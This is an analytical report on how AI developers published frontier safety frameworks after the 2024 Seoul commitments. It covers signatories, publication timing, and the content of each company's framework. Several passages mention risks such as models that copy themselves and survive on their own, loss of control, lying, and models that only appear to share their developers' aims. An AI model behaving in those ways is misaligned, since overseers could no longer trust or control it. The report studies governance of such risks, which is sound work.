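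A simpler difference, which overlaps with all of these, is whether the White House commitments of July 2023 named a company's model. Wang and colleagues report that the commitments listed OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan as examples of the most powerful language models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google became the first three publishers. Meta and Microsoft had no model on the list, so a policy for the most dangerous models of the future may have seemed less urgent to them. Amazon is again the exception, since it had a model on the list but was not among the first three. With only six companies to compare, that one exception leaves the explanation uncertain.

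## The Seoul commitments and the Paris deadline, May 2024 to February 2025

The AI Seoul Summit opened on 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its framework. That day, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would have a framework by the start of the next summit, in Paris on 10 February 2025. Signing was voluntary and the governments set no penalty for missing the deadline, but a signatory without a framework after that date would be breaking its promise.

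### What the signatories promised

The UK government's text opens with the promise to publish a safety framework. Eight numbered paragraphs then set out what companies should do and disclose, and three of them contain the core of a framework.

Under paragraph II, each company would set the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It would explain how it had chosen them, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate". Under paragraph III, the company would explain how it planned to keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by protecting unreleased weights. Paragraph IV covers a model that reaches a threshold. The company could continue developing or deploying it only if it judged that the remaining risk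 would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard could achieve that, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

In the other paragraphs, companies commit to assess risks throughout a model's life, keep investing in safety methods, assign clear responsibilities internally and publish information about all of this. They also commit to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking whether they follow their own frameworks.

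Companies kept a good deal of discretion. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether its models had crossed them. Companies could withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They were still supposed to share more with bodies such as their home governments. They could also change their approach if they publicly explained why.

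The definition of "frontier AI" left another gap. The commitments applied only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so a company whose models trailed the leaders could argue that it had nothing to assess. The better reading is that it still had to explain publicly what it would do if it built a frontier model, because it had agreed to publish a framework.

Several people quoted in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) saw the commitments as a first step towards law. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but thought regulation would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

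Some of the executives quoted paid more attention than others to the safety frameworks their companies had agreed to publish. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France. Nick Clegg of Meta talked about the release of Llama 3, the company's latest open model, and about streamlining international initiatives, but didn't mention a framework.

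### Who signed and who did not

| Home country | Original signatories, 21 May 2024 | Added by 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | None |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | None |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
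| France | Mistral AI | None |

MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, noticed the four additions on 7 February and asked the British technology ministry about them, but got no response.

DeepSeek was the most conspicuous company not to sign. MLex noted that its free app had just sent Nvidia's share price down, because of reports that DeepSeek's model did not need Nvidia's most powerful chips. Alibaba and Tencent didn't sign either, although both had invested in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which did. ByteDance, Baidu and Moonshot AI are also missing from the list of signatories.

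Almost every leading American developer signed. Apple didn't, even though it joined the White House commitments two months after Seoul.

### Ten frameworks by the deadline

Ten of the twenty signatories probably published on schedule. Nine of them were among the original sixteen, and the tenth was Magic.

| Developer | First published | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Dated policy |
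| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Dated framework |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Dated framework |
| Magic | Between 17 May 2024 and 3 February 2025 | Position in METR's index |
| Naver | Between 17 May 2024 and 3 February 2025 | Position in METR's index |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Catalogue date |
| G42 | About 6 February 2025 | Number in the file's address |
| Cohere | Probably 6 to 8 February 2025 | File name and position in METR's index |
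| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | The document's change log |
| Amazon | Probably 9 or 10 February 2025 | File name and position in METR's index |

Several of these dates depend on METR's undated index from early 2025. The index seems to list companies in order of publication, since the frameworks with known dates all appear in chronological order. It lists Magic and Naver after Google DeepMind and before Meta.

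The Emerging Technology Observatory, which catalogues AI policies, dates Meta's framework (Meta, 2025) to 3 February and lists it as version 1.1. METR's index lists no earlier version, and Meta presented the framework as new that month, though the version number might suggest an earlier release.

G42 probably put its framework on its site on 6 February 2025, judging by the file's address. The address, which METR linked to in March 2025, contains the digits 951738822182. Without the first two digits, this is a Unix timestamp, a count of the seconds since the start of 1970, for that morning. Some website software labels uploads in this way. The date also fits G42's place in the index, between Meta and Microsoft.

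Amazon's publication date is the least certain of those near the deadline. The file name of its framework suggests when it was last edited, and if Amazon published more than a day after that, only nine companies met the deadline. xAI missed it, judging by the date of its draft. Nvidia probably missed it too, because METR still listed it as a non-publisher after adding xAI's draft to its index.

Five of the ten frameworks appeared in the last eight days before the deadline, and none of the others can be confidently dated to the last two weeks. Three of the five came from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, all very large American companies.

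Going by these dates, at most four of the sixteen signatories had published frameworks by December 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Naver. The reference site Longterm Wiki incorrectly says that 12 of the 16 had, a compliance rate of 75%. METR also counted twelve developers in March 2025, but its count includes Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the sixteen. The error may have come from dividing METR's later count by the original number of signatories.

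### What Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published

In February 2025, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published documents that were much closer to the first three frameworks than their answers to Britain's 2023 request had been.

| | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; advanced autonomy | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; automated AI research |
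| Risk levels | Moderate, high, critical | Low, medium, high, critical | One threshold in each area |
| If safeguards can't contain the risk | Stop development at the critical level | Pause development and deployment | Don't deploy |

In *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta says it first identifies catastrophic outcomes that it wants to prevent. It then works out how different attackers might use a model to cause them, and sets its thresholds by how much the model would help them. It also considers the technology's benefits.

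The thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios. *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, a critique by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, points out that the meaning of "uniquely" is unclear. If Meta's model and a rival's model could both guide an attacker through shutting down a power grid, then on a strict reading Meta's model would not uniquely enable the attack and so would not cross the threshold. The rival could use the same argument to excuse its own dangerous model.

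The critique also objected that Meta's framework covered only misuse, when experts expected AI agents, which act with little supervision, to spread during 2025. Meta added loss of control as a third area in a later version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. In the first version, Meta also promised to protect a dangerous model's weights only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable", which left the company to decide how much security was worth paying for.

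**Microsoft** produced the most procedural of the three documents. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) begins with a screening test, so that the company doesn't have to examine every model in depth:

1. Microsoft screens any model that it expects to have frontier capabilities, and any model with more than 10^26 operations of pre-training compute. The tests cover general abilities that tend to come before dangerous ones, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. Microsoft uses only tests on which the best models typically score below 70%, because a test that most models pass can no longer reveal a jump in ability.
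2. A model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment. Testers try to draw out its full abilities, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it tools, and rate it from low to critical in each risk area. In autonomy, for example, a model rates high if it can complete a range of general tasks that would take a person several days, and critical if it can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the human cost.
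3. If the rating is high or critical, Microsoft adds safeguards and tests again. It may deploy the model only once the rating has fallen to medium or low.
4. If Microsoft can't reduce the risk enough, it pauses development and deployment until it can.

Microsoft repeats both the screening and the deeper assessment at least every six months. Executives make the final decision on deployment.

**Amazon** wrote a shorter framework with three "Critical Capability Thresholds". Amazon first tests a model's maximum abilities and, if the model crosses a threshold, then tests whether the safeguards hold. Evaluators must report any crossing to senior leaders, including the chief security officer and legal counsel, and those leaders approve the safeguards before release. Amazon thanked METR, which introduced such frameworks in 2023, for feedback on the document.

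Amazon's thresholds are higher than Microsoft's. For example, a model might help a science graduate avoid several common mistakes in making a known biological weapon, though the graduate would probably still fail. Microsoft could rate that model high risk, because it gives meaningful help to someone with a science education. The model would not cross Amazon's threshold, which requires that a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" the weapon with its help.

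Microsoft compares its models with currently available tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and existing tools. Both standards can weaken as rival models improve, which Anthropic had tried to prevent in its own 2023 policy.

### The Midas Project's tracker

The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, checked the sixteen original signatories against the promise they had made. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker asked whether each company had publicly fulfilled every component by 10 February and gave letter grades. The Midas Project (2025) announced the results on 19 February:

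- Ten of the sixteen companies had failed to fulfil some component, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI.
- Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.
- Six companies received an F.
- Risk thresholds were vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also received credit in the tracker for addressing risks that safety experts had warned about, such as biological weapons and models that only appear to share their developers' aims.

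Most of the ten companies that failed had not published a framework by the deadline. Seven of the original signatories had none, if one follows METR in excluding the documents from IBM and Samsung. About three others published on time, but the tracker still lists them as falling short.

Meta was one of these, yet the Center for AI Policy commended it for fulfilling its commitments. The disagreement is partly about what companies had promised. Meta published a framework on severe risks before the summit, so it kept the part of the promise that had a deadline. The Midas Project also held companies to the detailed paragraphs of the commitments.

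That stricter standard is fair because the signatories agreed to the whole text, and other frameworks also fall short of it. Amazon's framework, for instance, has no conditions for halting development, although paragraph IV covers development as well as deployment. Google DeepMind, which revised its framework the same week Meta published its own, wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, although the Seoul text contains no such exception.

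The letter grades are harder to use than the count of failures because they combine whether a company kept its promise with how good its policy was, and because they reflect one organisation's view of what makes a policy good.

### Did the deadline cause publication or only set its date?

Among the thirteen original signatories that had no framework when they signed, the hazard rose sharply in the last days before the summit and then fell:

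| Period | Still waiting at the start | Published | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 to 2 February 2025 | 13 | 1 | 8% |
| 3 to 10 February 2025 | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| 11 February to December 2025 | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The last row uses the December 2025 copy of METR's index. By then, xAI was the only one of the seven to have published a framework.

The summit almost certainly determined the timing, because five companies in three countries would be very unlikely to finish within about a week of one another without a common deadline. But the timing doesn't show that they published because of the summit. If all five had already planned to publish at some point in 2025, the deadline would still have moved their frameworks into the same week, and few would have followed because the willing companies had already published.

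The British government's 2023 request is a better comparison because the same companies faced a similar question before they had promised to write frameworks. Amazon's reply, *AI Safety Summit*, described the measurement of frontier capabilities as "an evolving science" and explained how the company evaluated its existing models. Microsoft pointed to its collaboration with OpenAI and suggested that the government read the two companies' answers together. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each wrote a framework only after promising one by a fixed date.

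Companies might have published frameworks even without the Seoul commitments, because writing one had become easier. Anthropic had only just published the first framework in 2023. By early 2025, a company could copy from three well-known ones, and METR had published a comparison of their common elements.

The months before Seoul give a rough idea of how many companies would have published without the commitments. After Anthropic published, five of the six large companies that answered the British request had no framework. Two of them, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published within the next eight months without a deadline. At that rate, about one of the remaining three would have published in the nearly nine months between Seoul and Paris. The expected number was probably lower, since the companies keenest to publish had already done so. All three published, which suggests that the commitments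 produced at least one or two additional frameworks, though a difference that small could also be chance.

The companies' own statements also suggest that the Seoul commitments led to their frameworks, though some do so more strongly than others. Microsoft directly attributed its framework to the commitments, writing that it "has its genesis" in them. Meta described its framework as "in line with" its commitment, and Amazon called its own "consistent with" the commitments, but either company could have written that about a document it had already planned. The commitments therefore probably caused Microsoft's framework, while the evidence that they caused Meta's and Amazon's is mainly that neither company produced one in 2023.

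Dated internal drafts would settle how much the Seoul commitment influenced Amazon's framework. If Amazon had a draft before May 2024, the summit probably only sped up the work, but if nobody there had started one, the commitment was the main reason for the framework.

Half of the signatories published frameworks on schedule, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed, published none. This is limited evidence that the commitments led companies to publish, because companies that already intended to write a framework had more reason to sign. The United States also had almost no comparable developers that did not sign. Apple is the obvious candidate, but its models were not among the most capable.

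Chinese developers allow a closer comparison, because some signed the commitments and others with similar models did not. Signing made no visible difference among them. Zhipu AI signed in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI had signed by February 2025, but none of the three had published a framework by the end of 2025. Neither had DeepSeek or Alibaba, which had not signed.

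## Small and non-US developers that met the deadline

Of the ten developers that probably met the deadline, four were small or based outside the US: Magic, a start-up in San Francisco; Naver in South Korea; G42 in the United Arab Emirates; and Cohere in Canada. Only Magic and Cohere were small. None of the four was a leader in AI capability, so each had to decide what to promise about dangers that its own models probably didn't pose yet. Many of the commitments that Magic, Naver and G42 made would apply only to more capable models, while Cohere mostly described security work it already did.

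### Magic

Magic builds models that write software. TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, an unsigned catalogue of AI vendors, lists Magic as founded in 2022, with 51 to 200 employees and $465 million in funding. It also mentions a reported model that could process 100 million tokens (pieces of words) at once. The catalogue is undated, so Magic may have been smaller when it published its framework.

Magic published its AGI Readiness Policy between 17 May and 29 August 2024. METR's first report on frameworks, dated 29 August, mentions the policy in a footnote but doesn't include it among the three detailed frameworks. METR's index lists Magic before Naver, which suggests that Magic had published by early August.

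The policy covers cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, and "potentially" biological weapons. Magic called its danger levels illustrative, but some are specific. According to METR's extracts, one warning sign in cybersecurity is a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find a new software flaw or break critical infrastructure. Another is a model that gives a talented computer science undergraduate a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure with three months and $1 million of computing.

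Magic left most of the work for later. It promised to develop detailed tests for these dangers before deploying "frontier coding models", and to tighten its security "if and when" it saw evidence that its models were proficient in the dangerous areas.

The security trigger is the weaker of the two because it depends on evidence that Magic might not have. The company didn't have to finish its detailed tests until it was ready to deploy, but a thief can steal a model's weights before then. A dangerous model could therefore spend months in development under ordinary security. General benchmarks might give an earlier warning, and METR notes that Magic relied on them more than most companies did.

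### Naver

Naver's services reach tens of millions of people. In August 2024, Naver described its main model, HyperCLOVA X, as a frontier model and the world's third "hyper-scale" generative model (Naver, 2024).

Naver first published its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) on 17 June 2024, according to the framework itself and Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI*. That was 27 days after the Seoul summit and almost eight months before any other original signatory published a new framework. Naver (2024) posted an English version on 7 August.

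Naver's framework covers misuse and loss of control in different ways. For misuse, Naver considers whether a system has a general or special purpose and how much it needs safety guardrails. It may deploy a general-purpose system with monitoring if the need is low, but only after further safety measures if the need is high. It restricts a special-purpose system to authorised users if the need is low and doesn't deploy it if the need is high. Naver's example of a special use is biochemical weaponisation.

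To address the risk of loss of control, Naver aims to assess its frontier systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold since the last assessment. Naver doesn't say how it would measure a sixfold increase. Ordinary test scores won't work, because a model that scores 50% can't improve to 300%. Naver suggests training compute as an indicator, which is probably the only workable one.

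The quarterly testing schedule applies only to models that Naver classes as "frontier AI", not to those it classes as "hyperscale AI". Naver had used both terms for HyperCLOVA X, so outsiders can't tell from the labels whether quarterly testing had to begin at once. Naver specifies when to run a test but not which result would make the risk of losing control unacceptable, so the company still has to decide what to do about the result.

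### G42

G42 is a technology holding group in Abu Dhabi. Its AI company, Inception, had released Jais, a language model for Arabic and English. G42 (2025) announced its framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the deadline. This matches the date in the file's web address.

In biology, one of the two risk areas that G42 tracks, a model would cross the line if it enabled someone with only introductory experience to develop a weapon, or helped to design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. As models become more dangerous, G42 moves them up two ladders of protection. G42's summary of the framework describes them roughly as follows:

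| Level | Limits on deployment | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | None beyond the ordinary, and G42 might release the model openly |
| 2 | Real-time monitoring and filtering of prompts | Access controls and simulated attacks |
| 3 | Adversarial testing and gradual release | Encryption, and access that needs more than one person's approval |
| 4 | Maximum safety protocols | Maximum security |

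At level 4, the company's security should withstand concerted, state-backed attempts at theft. A developer whose models are all at level 1 can adopt this scheme without building such security. G42 also planned to phase in the other measures, spending the first six months on governance and basic security and the next six on expanding safeguards and testing.

Some of G42's promises applied regardless of what its models could do. The company set up a governance board, promised annual external reviews and said it would publish a transparency report. These measures take real work, even for a developer that expects its models to stay at level 1.

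The announcement slightly overstated the framework's scope. It listed "autonomous decision-making risks" among those G42's thresholds would assess, but the company's summary mentions autonomy only as a possible future addition.

### Cohere

TrustAtlas lists Cohere, which makes the Command R models, as having 201 to 1,000 employees and $970 million in funding, and describes its models as not always at the frontier.

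Cohere may have missed the deadline by a day. It announced its framework in a blog post dated 11 February (Cohere, 2025), but METR's index lists Cohere before Microsoft, which published on 8 February, so the document may have been online before the announcement. The safest date to record is a range from 6 to 11 February. If Cohere published on 11 February, at most nine developers met the deadline, and of the original signatories that had not published eight days before it, the share that did so in time falls from 42% to 33%.

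Cohere (2025) labelled its framework version 1.0 and presented it as an account of how the company helps businesses build safe and secure products. Most of the security measures that METR quotes are standard at any careful software company: multifactor authentication, penetration testing, code reviews and rewards for reporting bugs. Cohere restricts internal access to unreleased model weights more tightly.

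Cohere's framework was easy to adopt because it has no capability thresholds, so the company didn't have to commit to future work that it might never need. The omission also helps to explain Cohere's low score from Stelling and colleagues, since a description of current practice doesn't show outsiders what a developer would do with a more dangerous model.

### How to write a framework cheaply

Carrying out a framework costs far more than writing one. A company might have to hire biologists, run trials with novices and protect its weights against professional hackers. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, postpones nearly all of this until a model does well on ordinary benchmarks.

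Under the template, a developer starts with cheap tests of general ability and of skills related to weapons, hacking and AI research. If a model scores below the threshold on every test, and the developer hasn't specially trained it on chemical or biological data, the developer treats it as not posing a catastrophic risk. Otherwise, a second, much more demanding set of measures takes effect.

METR leaves the thresholds blank for each developer to fill in but supplies reference scores from leading models. The example below uses METR's reference scores with invented thresholds and models.

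| Test | Reference score | Threshold | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | GPT-4o, 85.7% | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | GPT-4o, 57.4%; human experts, 79% | 45% | 36% | 47% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 48.8% | 40% | 22% | 35% |

1. The first model is below all three thresholds. The developer publishes the scores with the release and keeps forecasting how much more training compute would take a model over a threshold.
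2. The second model exceeds the ProtocolQA threshold by two percentage points. One crossing is enough, so the developer must now run a full evaluation for dangerous capabilities. In biology, this could mean an uplift trial with harmless laboratory tasks.
3. The developer has four weeks from the start of that evaluation to confirm that its security is good enough for what the model can do. If it can't, it stops further frontier development until it can.
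4. Suppose the second model used 2 × 10^24 operations of effective compute. The developer must repeat the full evaluation for any model that uses four times as much, 8 × 10^24, and at least every six months in any case.

This makes sense for a small company because a model well behind the leaders is unlikely to be the first to make a new kind of attack possible. The developer also has to decide in advance what it will do when it may be under pressure to release a promising model. But simple benchmarks can miss a dangerous skill. METR accepts that they are only a rough proxy, so it advises developers to set the thresholds well below the scores of leading models and human experts.

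The savings also shrink over time. METR suggested thresholds below the best scores of early 2024, and many cheaper models have since passed those scores. A developer that adopted the same thresholds in 2026 might have to start the expensive work immediately.

Magic and Naver probably couldn't have used the template, because it cites a paper from December 2024 and both had published their frameworks by then. G42 and Cohere might have seen the template, but there is no evidence that either copied it.

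Naver seems to have taken its testing schedule from Google DeepMind, which had used the same two numbers in its framework 31 days earlier. Magic based its planned security measures on a report by RAND, an American research institute, about protecting model weights.

Borrowing a framework became easier after the deadline, when METR released a sample, the *Example Safety and Security Framework*, into the public domain in English, French and simplified Chinese. It closely follows the EU's draft Code of Practice, although METR warns that nobody has checked it for legal compliance. A small developer can copy the text for free but still has to decide which commitments it can keep.

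G42 credited METR and SaferAI with supporting the development of its framework. SaferAI's founder, Campos (2025), said in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI had co-written G42's framework. Campos also co-authored the SaferAI assessment that scored G42 against its competitors, so G42's score warrants some caution.

METR offers to talk to any frontier developer considering a framework. Neither G42 nor SaferAI has said how much of the text outsiders wrote. Even so, a company with no specialists in catastrophic risk could get a framework written, so a lack of staff is a weak excuse for publishing nothing.

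### What each company gained

Cohere's motive is the best documented. In its announcement, Cohere said businesses needed AI that protected their data and intellectual property, and it linked the framework to its customers' needs and its industry commitments. Carahsoft, a technology reseller, has since used the framework as sales material, offering it to government agencies as a white paper and describing it as "specifically designed for public sector deployment". It is unknown whether the framework has won Cohere any contracts.

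Magic's commercial reasons for publishing a policy are less obvious. TrustAtlas found none of the usual security certificates for Magic, whereas Cohere had two of the main ones. A company that wanted to reassure cautious corporate buyers would probably get those certificates first. Magic may also have signed the Seoul commitments only after publishing its policy.

A more likely reason is Magic's goal, which Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes as automating AI research and code generation. Magic's policy treats a model that can replace high-level AI researchers as a danger, so the company would cross one of its own thresholds if it succeeded. It therefore had more reason than most start-ups to plan for that. This is an inference from its product, because the reasons Magic gave are general ones about preparing for more capable systems.

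G42 said it published its framework because of the promise it had made in Seoul. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) likewise described the framework as the culmination of that promise and of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration.

G42 also depended on American technology, and its announcement named Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as partners. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, so G42 had good reason to show that it would guard powerful models against theft. But the framework can't have created these partnerships, which already existed. G42 later announced a joint project called Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. The framework may have helped reassure these companies, but none of them connects it to the project in the statements quoted here. The Technology Innovation Institute, which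 is also in Abu Dhabi and signed on the same day as G42, still had no framework in December 2025.

Naver may have wanted to please its government, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, and it published its framework long before it had to. This evidence is circumstantial, and Samsung, another South Korean signatory, produced only a document on AI that runs on its devices. Naver did gain some international standing. It presented the framework at the UN later in 2024 along with its other safety policies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shares AI Safety Policy Cases at the UN*.

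Naver may also have published its framework to support its plans abroad. Asia Business Daily linked the framework to the global market in a June 2024 headline, and Naver has since written about working with other countries on "safe sovereign AI", meaning models adapted to local languages and cultures. Foreign governments would be natural partners for that work, and Naver could show them a published framework. Naver's stated aim, however, was to address public concerns about AI safety.

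### The frameworks in 2026

By December 2025, METR's index recorded updates to the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but none to those of Magic, Naver, G42 or Cohere. Of those four, only Naver is known to have published a new version since.

**Cohere** still trains language models. In mid-2026, it advertised Command A+ on its website as its "fastest, most powerful language model yet", though that doesn't make it a frontier model. Cohere also published *Building trust in AI*, an article on its governance, in December 2025. It is unclear whether the article changed the framework.

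**G42** still offered its framework for download in May 2026, and its page didn't mention a new version. The company remains active in AI, but it's unclear whether it trains models close to the frontier.

**Magic** is the hardest to assess. Sequoia Capital says the company "is training frontier models", but the statement is undated and comes from an investor. Until there is better evidence, an analyst should record Magic's status in 2026 as unknown. This uncertainty doesn't affect Magic's place in the event history, because it has already published its framework.

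**Naver**'s *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), dated 7 July 2026, calls the company's 2024 framework a "Beta" and shifts its focus to services, such as Naver's shopping agent. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reports that the company presented the new framework at a forum on AI safety in Seoul.

Naver said it made the change because it now combines its own models with other companies' models, and because the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another. South Korea's AI Basic Act had also taken effect in January 2026, and Naver uses the law's category of "high-impact AI" to decide which services need the most scrutiny. The new version sorts risks by who they affect (users, the public or the wider market for AI services) and by what is at stake (physical safety, economic value or fair treatment). A high-risk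 service needs an impact assessment before launch and further safety evaluations afterwards.

The new document covers frontier models in much less detail. It has no separate scale for loss of control, and it drops both the three-month schedule and the sixfold trigger. On its own, it might not meet this report's definition, because it deals mainly with products and sets no limit on model capabilities. Naver still develops models, and it hasn't clearly withdrawn the 2024 framework. A later copy of the 2024 framework names Naver's AI Safety Center, which was set up only in March 2026, as its manager. Naver may therefore still consider itself bound by the old testing schedule, but it hasn't said so.

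## Signatories that published late or not at all

Half of the twenty signatories had no finished framework on 10 February 2025. Three of those ten were the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. The other seven developers came from four countries. By the end of 2025, METR counted frameworks from only two of those seven, xAI and Nvidia.

| Signatory | What it published | Latest known status |
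|---|---|---|
| xAI | A draft in February 2025 and a final text in August 2025 | Revised version in force from 30 June 2026 |
| Nvidia | A risk assessment, by March 2025 | Published |
| Mistral AI | No framework | Still none on 3 June 2026 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No framework | Still none in December 2025 |
| Inflection AI | No framework | Still none in December 2025, and possibly no longer a frontier developer |
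| IBM | A summary of its existing AI governance | Not a framework by METR's count |
| Samsung | A framework for AI that runs on its devices | Not a framework by METR's count |

### xAI's draft and final text

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, probably did publish something by the deadline. xAI (2025) gave the first draft of its Risk Management Framework a file name with the date 10 February 2025. METR's March report linked to a second copy, which xAI (2025) dated 20 February and which opens in the same words. Going by the second copy alone, xAI was ten days late. The first copy's file name doesn't prove that the public could read it that day, but The Midas Project later counted xAI's promise of a final version from 10 February, which suggests that they could.

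If a draft counts from the day it appears, eleven signatories met the deadline instead of ten. Among the original signatories that had not published by the start of each period, the share that published in the last eight days before the deadline rises from 42% to 50%, and the share that published in the rest of 2025 falls from 14% to zero. Nvidia, which signed later, becomes the only signatory known to have published its first framework after the deadline, unless Cohere or Amazon was a day late.

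xAI expected the draft to apply only to "future models not currently in development", so it placed no limits on any version of Grok, the company's chatbot, that was already in use or in training. xAI planned to release an updated version of the draft within three months.

The draft did outline a fairly demanding test. xAI listed six benchmarks of biological and cyber skills, each with a placeholder threshold of "X%" and an example value. On a test of practical virology, the example was 15%, when the best models already scored 35.4% and expert virologists averaged 22.1%. On a set of hacking challenges, the example was 30%, and the leading model of 2024 scored 35%. xAI wrote that its safeguards would be adequate only if Grok stayed within the thresholds, so a model as capable as its rivals would have passed only if the safeguards kept it from using those skills. However, the draft allowed xAI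 to release a model that exceeded a threshold if the benefits outweighed the risks, for instance if the model would help cyber defenders more than attackers.

The Midas Project noticed that xAI had missed its 10 May deadline for publishing the final version of its safety policy. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes TechCrunch's report on the missed deadline, and Çelebi (2025) covered it on 14 May in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. Both accounts say the draft was released at the Seoul summit, but that summit took place nine months before the draft appeared, and the February summit was in Paris.

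xAI still had no final framework when it released its next major model, Grok 4, in July. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the release with Musk's warnings about AI. The same month, the Future of Life Institute urged xAI in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) to bring the company's "current draft safety framework" up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

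Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4's cyber capabilities exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework. They also object that xAI released the model without a model card after committing to share its test results. The second criticism is slightly too strong, because xAI had said only that it "may publish" benchmark results. The first also needs qualifying, because the draft gave its thresholds only as examples. But a finished framework should have settled in advance how to handle a model like Grok 4, and xAI's own deadline for finishing one had passed two months before the release.

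xAI (2025) dated its final text 20 August 2025, 102 days after the date it had set itself. The new version covered existing models and described some safeguards in more detail than the draft had. In biology and chemistry, for example, xAI worked with outside specialists to identify critical steps towards a weapon, such as getting around controls on restricted supplies. It then used filters to block help with those steps. In other respects the final text was weaker:

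| | Draft, February 2025 | Final text, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models not yet in development | xAI's models, including Grok |
| Thresholds for dangerous skills | Example values for six tests | None |
| Thresholds for behaviour | Example values for lying and for undesirable goals | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry; lies less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure |
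| If someone is using xAI's systems to cause serious harm | xAI "would" take steps to cut off their accounts | xAI "may" take such steps |
| If running a system makes a catastrophe materially more likely | xAI "would" shut it down temporarily | xAI "may" shut it down temporarily |

The change from testing skills to testing behaviour matters more than the softer verbs, because a fixed refusal rate doesn't require stronger protection as a model becomes more capable. Suppose that two models each answer 4% of restricted questions. One gives textbook-level detail, while the other can work out why an expert's experiment failed. Both pass xAI's test, but an answer that slips through is far more dangerous from the second model.

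xAI set no numerical limit for cyberattacks. It relied on training its models to refuse clearly criminal requests, because outside testers had found the models less capable than a human professional. It did not specify what protections it would add if the models reached that level.

The scores from Stelling and colleagues show the same imbalance. xAI scored 31% for describing how a model might lead to harm, second only to Meta, but 5% for reducing the risk, the lowest of the twelve companies. It scored 16% overall.

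xAI has revised the document at least twice since. The version that xAI (2025) dated 30 December has a new title, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, and a statement that it complies with California's law, which took effect two days later. xAI (2026) put another version into effect on 30 June. The company had missed its own date by more than three months but had a text ready for the statutory one.

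### Nvidia's risk assessment

According to METR's lists, Nvidia published its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* in February or March 2025, probably just after the deadline. A delay of a few weeks is a minor failing for a company that may have signed only three days before the deadline. Whether the document meets the terms Nvidia signed is harder to judge and depends on how the company's risk process works.

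Simkin and colleagues describe two stages. In the first, staff rate a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and how independently it acts, and the highest rating decides its category. A text generator for shops, for example, would rate only 2 for its capabilities but would move up to category 4 if it worked as an autonomous agent under human oversight. A frontier model belongs in category 5 because nobody can list everything it might do. It needs a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee.

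In the second stage, staff score each hazard from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors is worth 0.5, 1 or 2 points, with more points for hazards that last longer, strike faster or are harder to detect or predict. The number of people harmed isn't in the formula. Compare a catastrophic attack with a routine fault:

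- The attack is very unlikely (1), permanent (2), instantaneous (2), undetectable beforehand (2) and random (2). It scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16.
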